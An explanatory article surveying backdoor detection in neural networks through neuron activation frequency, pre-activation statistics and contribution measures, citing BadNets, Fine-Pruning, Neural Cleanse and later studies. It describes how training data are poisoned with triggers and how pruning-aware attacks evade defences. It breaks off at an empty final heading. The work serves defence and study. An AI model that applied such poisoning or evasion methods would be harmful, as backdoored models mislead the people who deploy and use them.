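# Neuron activation frequency and contribution as signs of a backdoor in a neural network

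## What a backdoor is and what can be read from neurons

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained neural network that produces an output an attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On a clean input, one without the trigger, the network behaves normally. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small changes computed to fool a network on one particular image. An adversarial change can fool a network that nobody has tampered with, but in their account it does not carry over to other images. A trigger works on arbitrary images because somebody altered the network beforehand.

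That alteration must be somewhere in the network's parameters. An analyst might hope to find it by looking for neurons that are active unusually often or contribute unusually much to a prediction. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from image classifiers in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

### Planting a backdoor

In an example from *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a classifier sorts photographs from a subset of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, into three classes. An attacker wants it to answer "tabby cat", one of the three classes, for any photograph that carries a small patch, called the trigger. "Tabby cat" is the target class, the output that the backdoor produces. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, is 10%.

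They followed the method in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker picks training images at random, adds the trigger patch to copies of them, relabels the copies as the target class and puts them into the training set. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to shrink the gap between its predictions and the labels. The copies may show dogs, birds or anything else, but they all contain the patch, so predicting "tabby cat" from the patch is an easy way to get all of their labels right. The network also keeps learning from the untouched photographs, which are still in the training set with their correct labels.

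Gu and colleagues tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They planted 90 backdoors, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and the backdoored networks failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A user who checks accuracy on clean test images would therefore not notice the backdoor. The trigger can also be a physical object. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, a backdoored sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

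The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reached 100% on a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, but only 77% on a speech recogniser with a noise pattern as the trigger. The rate matters when reading neurons because a triggered input on which the backdoor fails may look much like a clean one inside the network. A backdoor can have a high success rate with little poisoning. Wang and colleagues used poisoning rates of 10 to 20%, while Jin and colleagues got 98% attack success with a rate of 1% on a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network.

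### Layers, neurons and logits

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and turns them into a new list of numbers, and each entry in the list is the output, or activation, of one neuron. In symbols,

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} holds the activations of the previous layer, w_i and b_i are weights and biases that training has set, and φ is a nonlinear function. The quantity inside the brackets is the pre-activation. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Liu and colleagues call a neuron "active" when its output is above zero and "dormant" when its output is exactly zero.

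ReLU outputs zero for any negative pre-activation (the neuron's value before ReLU), which hides how close the neuron was to switching on. A slightly different input might switch on a neuron with a pre-activation of −0.1, but no ordinary input would switch on one at −20. *Preactivation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* therefore examined the pre-activations and found that, in backdoor neurons, their moments (statistics such as the mean and the variance) differ clearly between clean and poisoned data.

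Most of these experiments use convolutional networks, in which a layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of values, one for each position, and this grid is called a channel. Backdoor studies commonly treat a whole channel as one neuron and reduce its grid to a single number. Jin and colleagues average the grid and count the neuron as activated if the average is above zero.

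The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. As a made-up example, suppose a photograph of a dog gives logits of 4 for "dog", 1 for "tabby cat" and 0 for "bird". The probability of "dog" is then about 94%. Now suppose the attacker's patch switches on one extra neuron in the last hidden layer, with an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 on the "tabby cat" logit. This raises that logit by 6, to 7, and the probability of "tabby cat" from about 5% to about 95%. The "dog" logit is still 4, so the extra neuron has outweighed the evidence for a dog without removing it.

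### Two signals, and two expectations about them

A neuron's activation frequency is the share of a given set of inputs on which its activation exceeds a given threshold. Its contribution is the part of an output that a given rule attributes to it. In the dog example, the obvious rule is to multiply weight by activation, which gives a contribution of 6 to the "tabby cat" logit. Other rules can give the same neuron quite different contributions.

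Contribution might reveal a backdoor because the trigger has to override whatever the image really shows. In the example, "dog" led "tabby cat" by 3, and a clearer photograph of a dog would give a larger lead. A backdoor that works on nearly every image has to shift the logits toward its target by more than nearly all of these leads. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) makes a similar calculation for a small ReLU network with two neurons for normal features and one for the poisoned feature. To classify poisoned examples accurately, the network needs a much larger weight on the poison neuron than on the other two. But this network has only one neuron for the poisoned feature. In a real network, thirty neurons could each add 0.2 to the target logit, for the same total of 6, and none of them would have to stand out.

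When every triggered image carries the same patch, a neuron that detects the patch should be active on all of them, whatever else they show, so its activation frequency can be a sign of a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes a similar regularity across whole layers. In a successfully backdoored network, the trigger moves a layer's activations in a similar direction from one image to the next, while in a clean classifier the same trigger leaves the distribution of activations almost unchanged. The patch alone therefore does not produce this regularity, which the network learns in training.

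Researchers have formed two expectations about backdoor neurons that seem contradictory. One is that they are inactive. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network that were active if and only if the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in face and speech recognition, and based a defence on removing neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The other expectation is that backdoor neurons activate strongly and often. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how differently they responded to clean and triggered images. In their digit network, the top 1% had an average activation of 1.19 on clean images and 4.74 on triggered ones. In their traffic-sign network, the averages were 42.86 and 304.05.

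Both can be true because they refer to different sets of inputs. Imagine a training set of 900 clean photographs, 300 in each of three classes, one of which is "tabby cat". The set also contains 100 patched copies labelled "tabby cat", and one neuron detects the patch perfectly. Its activation frequency is zero on the clean photographs, 100% on the patched ones, 10% over the whole training set, and 25% among the images labelled "tabby cat". An analyst would miss this neuron by looking for the most active neurons over the training set, but would find it by looking for the least active neurons on clean photographs. The second search would also return neurons that contribute to neither the network's accuracy nor the backdoor. Liu and colleagues found many such neurons when they removed neurons in increasing order of average activation on clean inputs, as the earliest removals affected neither.

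An activation frequency therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers. Backdoor neurons can also activate on clean inputs. The neurons that Wang and colleagues picked out had average activations well above zero on clean images, and Liu and colleagues designed an attack that concentrates clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons.

### What the analyst has to work with

An analyst is in the best position when their data include triggered examples. The data may be a suspect training set or inputs caught while the network was in use. The analyst can then measure both activation frequency and contribution with the trigger present. If they also know the trigger, they can add it to clean inputs and measure the trigger-activated change, which is the difference in a neuron's activation between the same inputs with and without the trigger.

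More often, the triggered examples are unmarked and mixed in with the rest. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) offers a way to separate them. The network gives a patched dog and a real tabby cat the same label, but for different reasons, and their activations tend to fall into two clusters. The clustering algorithm returns two clusters even when no examples are poisoned, so the analyst needs a further test to decide whether one of them is suspect.

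Many analysts have only clean data, for example because they outsourced the training of a network and kept back some test images of their own. They can measure frequency and contribution on ordinary inputs, and so can find dormant neurons, but they cannot observe how any neuron responds to the trigger. They can still use the clean data as a baseline. *BadActs* (2024), which works on Transformer networks, models the normal range of each neuron's activations on clean data and then scores every new input by how far its activations stray from that range. Such a method can flag a backdoor only once a triggered input arrives. Wang and colleagues instead use clean images to reconstruct a likely trigger. If the reconstruction is good, the analyst can observe approximately how neurons respond to the real trigger.

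Activation frequency is the share of inputs that activate a neuron, so it cannot be computed from the weights alone. The analyst can still look for unusually large weights, such as a strong link from one neuron to one logit, which the calculation in *Poison as a Cure* gives some reason to expect. But a neuron's contribution also depends on its activation, so a large weight has no effect if the neuron never becomes active. When Jin and colleagues lack data, they feed the network random noise. Both frequency and contribution can then be computed, though a neuron's frequency on noise may differ a good deal from its frequency on photographs.

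*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects attacks and defences so that methods can be compared on equal terms. It similarly classifies 27 defence and detection algorithms by their inputs: the backdoored model, a subset of clean data or the poisoned dataset. Many of those that repair a trained network take the model and some clean data, though one, CLP, takes only the model.

### Unusual, causal, malicious

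After flagging a neuron, an analyst still has to answer three separate questions before concluding that the network contains an attack, and these questions require different kinds of evidence.

Every layer has a most active neuron and a top 1%, so whether a neuron is unusual depends on what it is compared with. *UNIT* (2024) used Shap, a tool that credits parts of a network's output to its components, to select the 1% most important neurons in the twelfth layer on poisoned inputs, both in a clean model and in backdoored ones. In the backdoored models, these neurons had far higher activations on 1,000 poisoned inputs than on 1,000 clean inputs, while in the clean model the two sets of activations were indistinguishable. Selecting neurons by importance alone, without comparing their activations on the two sets of inputs, would have flagged some in the clean model too.

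Only an intervention can show whether a neuron causes the behaviour. The standard one is ablation, which means setting the neuron to zero or to a reference value and seeing what changes. Strictly, a backdoor neuron is one whose ablation markedly weakens the backdoor, but the literature often uses the term more loosely. In *UNIT*, it covers the 1% of neurons that Shap selected. In *PBP* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, it covers the 20% of neurons in each layer with the highest sensitivity on triggered samples. A group that large probably includes some neurons that only receive a signal from the ones that cause the behaviour. Such a neuron could be active on every triggered input and still make no difference when removed.

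Even a neuron that passes the ablation test may not be part of an attack. Gu and colleagues point out that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently. If every tabby cat in an untampered set of training photographs happened to carry a date stamp, a network could learn to answer "tabby cat" whenever it detected the stamp. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they searched a face recogniser with 1,283 labels for any label that an unusually small pattern could make it output. They found the label they had infected, but also flagged 23 they had not. The warning was still somewhat useful, because those 23 labels were easier to produce this way than the rest. To call a learned rule malicious, an analyst also needs to know where the training data came from and what the network's owner wanted it to do.

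## Measuring how often a neuron activates

In symbols, the activation frequency of neuron j is

f_j(S, t) = |{x ∈ S : a_j(x) > t}| / |S|

where a_j(x) is the neuron's activation on input x, S is the set of inputs, t is the threshold, and the vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. The analyst has to choose t and S. In a convolutional network they also have to choose how to reduce a channel's grid of values to the single number a_j(x). The same neuron can look ordinary or extreme depending on these choices.

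### The threshold and the grid

Zero is the natural threshold with ReLU, but it is a weak test for a whole channel. ReLU leaves no negative values in the grid, so the average is above zero whenever any position is, and using the maximum instead would give the same result. If each position in a 6-by-6 grid were positive on 5% of images, independently of the others, the channel would count as active on 84% of images. Real positions are not independent, but a large grid still raises the measured frequency, and a neuron that already activates on nearly every clean image can hardly activate more often when the trigger is present.

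An analyst could instead set a separate threshold for each neuron, for example the value that the neuron exceeds on 1% of clean images. Every neuron then activates on the same fraction of clean images, so a higher frequency on other inputs is easy to notice.

The choice between average and maximum matters when the threshold is above zero. For example, if a small trigger patch produces a value of 16 at one position in a channel's 8-by-8 grid and zeros everywhere else, the channel's average is 0.25 and its maximum is 16. Another channel responds to fur with a value of 1 at all 64 positions, so its average and maximum are both 1. The fur channel is four times as active as the patch channel by average, but the patch channel is 16 times as active by maximum. A threshold of 0.5 on the average would count the patch channel as inactive on every triggered image.

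Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for this effect in a traffic-sign classifier with a small square as its trigger. They measured the size of the activations in the last convolutional layer with three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, which after ReLU equals the average times the number of values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares and gives more weight to large values. The L∞ norm is the largest value. The researchers compared clean images with the same images after adding the real trigger, a reconstructed one, or both. The highest norm they observed rose in every case, and the L∞ norm rose the most, as would be expected if the trigger causes a tall, narrow peak.

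They then tried to remove the backdoor by pruning (deleting) neurons with high peaks, starting at a threshold of about 32, the highest value on any clean image, and lowering it step by step. At a threshold of 7, the attack success rate had fallen from 81.6% to 48.4%, and accuracy on clean images from 96.9% to 95.2%. At 6, the success rate was still 43.0% and accuracy was down to 91.4%. Zheng, Tang and colleagues later tested this kind of pruning in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Six of the attacks still succeeded on 88 to 100% of triggered images. A maximum preserves a small trigger's peak better than an average does, but ordinary features can also have high peaks.

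### Other quantities called frequency

Some methods use "frequency" to mean how often a neuron is among the few in its layer that contribute most to a prediction. This selection frequency is relative to the other neurons in the layer. If a method selects 5 of 500 neurons for each prediction, the average selection frequency is always 1%. A neuron can activate on every input and never be selected if other neurons always contribute more.

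Other methods measure frequency for weights instead of neurons. A weight lies on an active path for a given input if it links two neurons in a chain of active neurons that runs through the network to the output. Its path frequency is the share of inputs for which it lies on such a path. This share cannot exceed the activation frequency of either neuron that the weight connects, and it can be far lower, since two neurons that each activate on half of the inputs may never activate together.

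### How an overall frequency hides a trigger

The rarer the triggered inputs are, the less an overall frequency reveals. Suppose that a neuron activates on 2% of clean inputs and on 100% of triggered inputs, and that 1% of the data carry the trigger. Its frequency over all the data is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0298, or 2.98%.

This overall frequency is unremarkable in a network whose neurons range from 0 to 100%, but the neuron activates fifty times as often on triggered inputs as on clean ones. The overall frequency obscures this difference because 99% of the inputs being averaged are clean.

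An analyst who cannot tell which inputs carry the trigger can still see part of the fiftyfold difference. In a set of 10,000 inputs, this neuron activates on 298, of which 198 are clean and 100 are triggered. If the analyst looks through those 298 inputs, they will find the trigger on about a third of them, compared with 1% of the full set. The analyst can also compare how often the neuron activates for each label. If there are ten classes of equal size and the attacker has relabelled all the triggered inputs as the target class, the neuron activates on about 11% of inputs with that label and on 2% of inputs with any other.

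One can also compare the neuron's activation frequency on the suspect data, 2.98%, with its frequency on a trusted set of clean inputs, 2%. But with 1,000 clean inputs, this gap is only about twice its standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling. Among thousands of neurons, many would show a gap that large by chance.

### Fine-Pruning and dormant neurons

Fine-Pruning, the defence proposed by Liu and colleagues, needs only clean inputs and assumes that backdoor neurons are dormant on them. The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and prunes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average. The defender stops pruning when accuracy on the clean inputs has dropped by more than a set amount, then fine-tunes the network by training it a little further on clean data.

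The ranking uses average activation, which depends on both how often and how strongly a neuron activates. A neuron that activates on 1% of clean inputs with a strength of 50 has an average of 0.5, so it ranks above a neuron that activates on every input with a strength of 0.4. Average activation and activation frequency agree only on neurons that never activate.

Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of their face, speech and traffic-sign networks. Removing the first neurons had no effect. Pruning then reached neurons that responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, and the attack success rate fell sharply. Finally, it reached neurons that the network needed for its ordinary task. The sharp fall came only after the researchers had removed 68 to 82% of the layer, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot observe this fall. When they stopped at a 4% loss of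 clean accuracy, pruning alone had cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

If a neuron is at zero on every clean input, fine-tuning alone on clean data leaves its weights unchanged, because small changes to them don't affect the network's output. Pruning removes such neurons, and fine-tuning then restores the accuracy lost on clean inputs.

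Pruning fails against what Liu and colleagues call the pruning-aware attack, which makes the backdoor share neurons with the ordinary task. In the face network under this attack, about 84% of the layer's neurons were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and pruning removed these first. By the time the backdoor began to weaken, clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning worked better because clean inputs activate the shared neurons, so training can change them. The table gives the attack success rate that remained after each defence.

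| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Original | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign attack is harder to remove because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. In the worst case, Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

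The pruning-aware attack raises a general problem for measuring activation frequency. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can depend on how strongly a ReLU neuron activates, and that a trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. In the first case, a neuron could activate on every clean input and every triggered one, so counting activations above zero would show no difference between them.

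### Later tests of the dormancy assumption

Results for Fine-Pruning vary widely, partly because researchers prune by different amounts. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested it against six attacks on ResNet-18, a common image network. After pruning, the average attack success rate was 19.6% on CIFAR-10, 65.4% on traffic signs and 33.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The BadNets patch attack still worked almost every time on all three datasets. But the researchers pruned only 20% of neurons, whereas Liu and colleagues had to remove 68 to 82%, so they may have stopped before reaching the neurons that carry the backdoor. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, also with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning cut the success rate of a BadNets attack to 3%.

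A more recent study, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), uses Fine-Pruning as a baseline and sets the pruning ratio automatically. It tries ratios from 10 to 95% and picks the largest one that keeps performance on clean data within 2.5% of the starting level.

Pruning the neurons that are least active on clean inputs does not help if other neurons carry the backdoor. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoored vision transformer in which pruning had to stop after 644 hidden neurons, or 3.49% of them, because clean accuracy had already fallen from 78.9% to 74.4%. The backdoor neurons were active on clean inputs, so they were not among the first to be pruned. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Pruning the neurons with the lowest firing rates on clean data left the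 attack success rate unchanged in three of the tests. The two largest drops were 25 and 28 percentage points, with standard errors of 14 and 27. The triggered training examples in this attack keep their correct labels, and the paper attributes the failure to the network learning the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean inputs.

*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested a network that generates molecules and found that quiet neurons carried part of the backdoor. After pruning the quietest 10%, 20% and 30% of neurons and fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 95%, 67% and 54%, but at 30% the share of valid molecules on clean inputs had dropped to 86%. All three papers propose attacks, so their authors have an interest in showing that a defence fails. Still, the papers cover very different networks, and pruning quiet neurons did not cleanly separate the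 backdoor from the ordinary task in any of them.

Even when Fine-Pruning works, the pruning may not be the reason. Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 10% and found that Fine-Pruning behaved much like plain fine-tuning. With both methods, the remaining attack success rate was highest at medium poisoning rates. They attribute this to how well the backdoored network already fits the clean data used for fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it classified 99% of those images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons' activations much more.

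Fine-tuning can also undo the effect of pruning. Iwahana and colleagues pruned neurons according to their own estimate of the trigger-activated change. In the traffic-sign network, this cut the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 0.3%. After they fine-tuned the pruned network on clean images, none of which contained the trigger, the rate rose to 98.8%. The remaining neurons must have kept enough of the backdoor for ordinary training to restore it.

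### Looking at the whole distribution

Activation frequency records whether a neuron activates on each input, but not how strongly. If the pre-activations of the earlier neuron with the overall frequency of 2.98% follow a bell curve on clean inputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.05 gives the clean frequency of 2%. If the curve for triggered inputs has the same width but a mean of 10, triggering 1% of inputs raises the frequency by about one percentage point. The variance of the pre-activations nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.99, because a few very large values affect the variance much more than the count.

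Zheng and colleagues built two tests on this idea. They take the maximum of each channel's grid of pre-activations. In an ordinary neuron, they found, the values for clean and triggered images follow nearly the same bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. In a typical backdoor neuron there are two curves. Their model for a neuron's values over a dataset with poisoning rate ρ is therefore a mixture of two Gaussians,

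(1 − ρ) N(μ, σ²) + ρ N(μ̂, σ̂²),

where N(μ, σ²) is the curve for clean inputs, with mean μ and variance σ², and N(μ̂, σ̂²) is the curve for triggered ones. In ordinary neurons the two means almost coincide, as do the two variances. In backdoor neurons the means differ.

#### The entropy test for mixed data

One of the tests is for an analyst who holds the poisoned training set but does not know which examples are poisoned. It relies on differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, defined for a density p as

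h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz.

Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. The analyst rescales each neuron's values to mean 0 and variance 1, so that the entropy depends only on the shape of the distribution. A Gaussian has an entropy of about 1.42 (using natural logarithms), and a mixture of two separate curves has less. For the example neuron, the entropy would be about 1.13 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.59 at 10%. The test flags a neuron if its entropy is more than a chosen number of standard deviations below its layer's average. Zheng and colleagues used three standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and four for Tiny ImageNet.

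The test cannot show what the smaller group of inputs has in common. A neuron that responds strongly only to horses would also produce two curves, and horses make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, the same share as the poisoned images in these experiments.

#### The batch-normalisation test for clean data

The other test needs a small set of clean inputs and a network that uses batch normalisation. In batch normalisation, a layer rescales each channel's values using their mean and variance. During training, the layer keeps running averages of both, and it uses these stored averages after training. If the training set was poisoned, the stored averages come from both clean and triggered inputs. The analyst can recompute the mean and variance on the clean inputs and look for channels where they differ from the stored averages.

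Zheng and colleagues measure the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For two Gaussians it is

D = log(σ_BN / σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_BN)²) / (2σ_BN²) − 1/2,

where μ and σ come from the clean inputs and μ_BN and σ_BN are the stored values. In the example, the clean mean and variance are 0 and 1, while the stored ones are 0.1 and 1.99, which gives a divergence of about 0.10. At a poisoning rate of 10% it would be 0.75. The test flags neurons whose divergence is unusually high for their layer. A neuron that responds only to horses should pass, as long as horses are as common in the clean sample as in the training set.

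However, batch normalisation computes its mean and variance over every position in the grid, so a small trigger's peak can be diluted, just as it can in an average. If the trigger affected only one position in 64, the variance in the example would rise by 1.6% at a poisoning rate of 1%, instead of nearly doubling, and by about 16% at a rate of 10%. In practice, a patch often affects more positions, because a neuron in a later layer receives information from a large part of the image.

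#### Assumptions and results

Both tests assume that pruning some neurons would weaken the backdoor, and that those neurons have separate curves for clean and triggered inputs. Zheng and colleagues say their methods work only when the mixture assumption holds. They based that assumption on observation and left out attacks that change the network's weights directly. An attacker who controls training might also remove the mismatch by recomputing the stored averages on clean images before handing the network over.

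The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results as the attack success rate before and after each defence.

| Trigger | Before | Fine-Pruning | Pruning by peak | Entropy test | Batch-normalisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, one target class | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Fixed pattern, each class mapped to the next | 93.9% | 66.8% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Fixed pattern, labels left correct | 98.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.9% | 7.0% |
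| Slight warping of the image | 99.7% | 1.0% | 99.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Second image blended in | 99.6% | 90.9% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Faint reflection | 98.4% | 76.0% | 98.5% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Different trigger for each image | 97.9% | 16.1% | 88.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Zheng and colleagues write that both tests bring the attack success rate below 1%, but only about half of these figures are that low. Still, neither test left a rate above 9% or lowered clean accuracy by as much as one percentage point. On Tiny ImageNet, the rates were below 2% for every attack except the reflection attack, which kept a rate of 17% after the entropy test and 24% after the batch-normalisation test. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the curves for clean and triggered images may lie closer together in this attack. Removing it also took more clean images, while ten were enough for the batch-normalisation test to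 remove three of the other attacks.

These experiments start from networks that contain a backdoor and measure how well pruning repairs them. Deciding whether an unknown network has a backdoor is harder. ResNet-18 has several thousand channels, and if their entropies followed a bell curve within each layer, a cut-off of three standard deviations would flag a few channels even in a network with no backdoor.

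## Measuring how much a neuron contributes to a prediction

A backdoor works by raising the target logit above the others, so an analyst looking for its neurons may measure how much each neuron contributes to that logit. There are several rules for calculating this contribution, and they can rank the same neurons very differently.

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has four neurons. On a clean photograph, their activations are 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 and 3.0. Adding the backdoor trigger to the photograph raises the third activation to 4.0 and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest way to measure each neuron's contribution is to multiply its activation by its weight on the target logit.

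| Neuron | Weight | Clean activation | Clean contribution | Triggered activation | Triggered contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | 1.6 | | 13.3 |

If the layer has no bias, the contributions add up to the target logit. On the triggered photograph, the third neuron contributes 12.0 of the total 13.3, so it is easy to find. On the clean photograph, the fourth neuron contributes the most, but it is unrelated to the backdoor. Ranking the neurons by weight puts the third one first on both photographs.

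The weight is how much the logit would rise if the activation rose by one unit, while the contribution is the part of the current logit that comes from the neuron. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Over ten years, each dollar grows to $1.05 in the first and $10 in the second. An investor who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first. The first investment contributed more to the total, even though an additional dollar would grow more in the second.

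### Gradients and gradient times activation

The gradient ∂s_c/∂a_j is the rate at which the logit s_c of class c changes with the activation a_j of neuron j. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the gradient is simply the weight from the neuron to the logit. For a neuron in an earlier layer, it is the sum of the effects along every path from the neuron to the logit. In a ReLU network, a path contributes the product of its weights if all the later neurons on it are active, and zero otherwise, so the gradient can change from one input to the next even though the weights stay the same.

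Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a measure called gradient times activation,

a_j · ∂s_c/∂a_j.

In the last hidden layer, a neuron's contribution to a prediction is its weight times its activation. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, use the same product for the inputs of an intrusion detector, multiplying each feature of a network-traffic record by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. The product's advantage over the activation or the gradient alone is that it stays the same if someone rescales a neuron and adjusts the next layer to compensate.

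Gradient times activation also estimates the effect of ablation. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives this for the probability of a language model's answer, and the argument is the same for a logit. If s_c(u) is the logit when neuron j has activation u, a straight-line approximation around its actual activation a_j gives

s_c(u) ≈ s_c(a_j) + (u − a_j) · ∂s_c/∂a_j.

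Setting u to zero shows that ablating the neuron lowers the logit by about a_j · ∂s_c/∂a_j. One backward pass gives this estimate for every neuron, whereas measuring the effects directly takes a separate run for each.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the output isn't linear in the neuron's activation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) describe two ways this can happen in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, and the examples here are adapted from theirs. Suppose the output rises with the activation until both reach 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, yet ablating it would lower the output from 1 to 0. Now suppose the output stays at zero until the activation reaches 1, then rises with a slope of 1. An activation of 1.1 gives an output of 0.1 but a score of 1.1, which is eleven times the output.

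Gradient times activation gives a score of zero to any neuron whose activation is exactly zero, however large its gradient. If the third neuron in the example were fully dormant on clean photographs, its gradient would still be 3.0, but its score would be the same as that of a neuron with no connection to the output.

The result also depends on which output is used. The derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. When a trigger makes the network highly confident in the target class, the gradient of that class's probability is therefore close to zero for all neurons, including those that carry the backdoor. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) avoids this by using logits. It also subtracts a neuron's average contribution across all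 classes, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the fourth neuron had a weight of 0.5 on every logit, its contribution of 1.5 would have no effect on the prediction, and this correction would reduce it to zero.

In a convolutional network, an analyst can measure a channel's contribution by computing gradient times activation at each position of its grid and adding up the results. Some networks average each grid just before the last layer, where a channel's contribution is its average times its weight. A small patch can then make a large contribution only if the peak activation or the weight is large. The patch channel from the earlier example had an average of 0.25, so with a weight of 3 it would add only 0.75 to the logit.

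### The gradient of the loss

Jin and colleagues use "neuron contribution" for a different quantity. Jin and colleagues take the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's average activation, using the input's true label. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy,

L = −Σ_k y_k log p_k,

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 if k is the label and 0 otherwise. Softmax makes log p_k equal to s_k − log Σ_m exp(s_m), and the y_k add up to 1, so

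L = −Σ_k y_k s_k + log Σ_m exp(s_m).

The derivative of the first term with respect to s_k is −y_k. The derivative of the second is exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m), which is p_k. Therefore

∂L/∂s_k = p_k − y_k,

the predicted probability minus the label. For a neuron in the last hidden layer with weight w_jk on logit k, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a_j = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_jk.

In the earlier example of a dog photograph, the logits for "dog", "tabby cat" and "bird" were 4, 1 and 0, and the probabilities were 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. With the true label "dog", the derivatives of the loss with respect to these logits are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. The neuron that detects the patch has a weight of 2 on "tabby cat" and 0 on the other classes, so its loss gradient is about 0.09. When the patch raises the "tabby cat" logit to 7, the probability of that class rises to 0.952 and the neuron's loss gradient rises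 to 1.90.

This twentyfold rise can occur without the patch. If an untampered network mistook an ordinary dog for a tabby cat with the same three logits, the derivatives would be the same. Any of its neurons with a weight of 2 on "tabby cat" and 0 on the other classes would score 1.90, whether active or not. All the derivatives are close to zero when a network is confident and correct, but when it is confident and wrong, a neuron's loss gradient is roughly its weight on the wrong class minus its weight on the true one. A high value therefore indicates a mistake, which a backdoor may or may not have caused.

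The loss gradient depends on the label as well as the photograph. In a poisoned training set, the photograph of the patched dog has the attacker's label, "tabby cat". With that label, the neuron's loss gradient is only 2 × (0.952 − 1), or about −0.10, because the network is giving the answer it learned. An analyst who uses the labels in a suspect dataset would therefore find the strongest examples of the backdoor among those with loss gradients closest to zero.

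### Layer-wise relevance propagation

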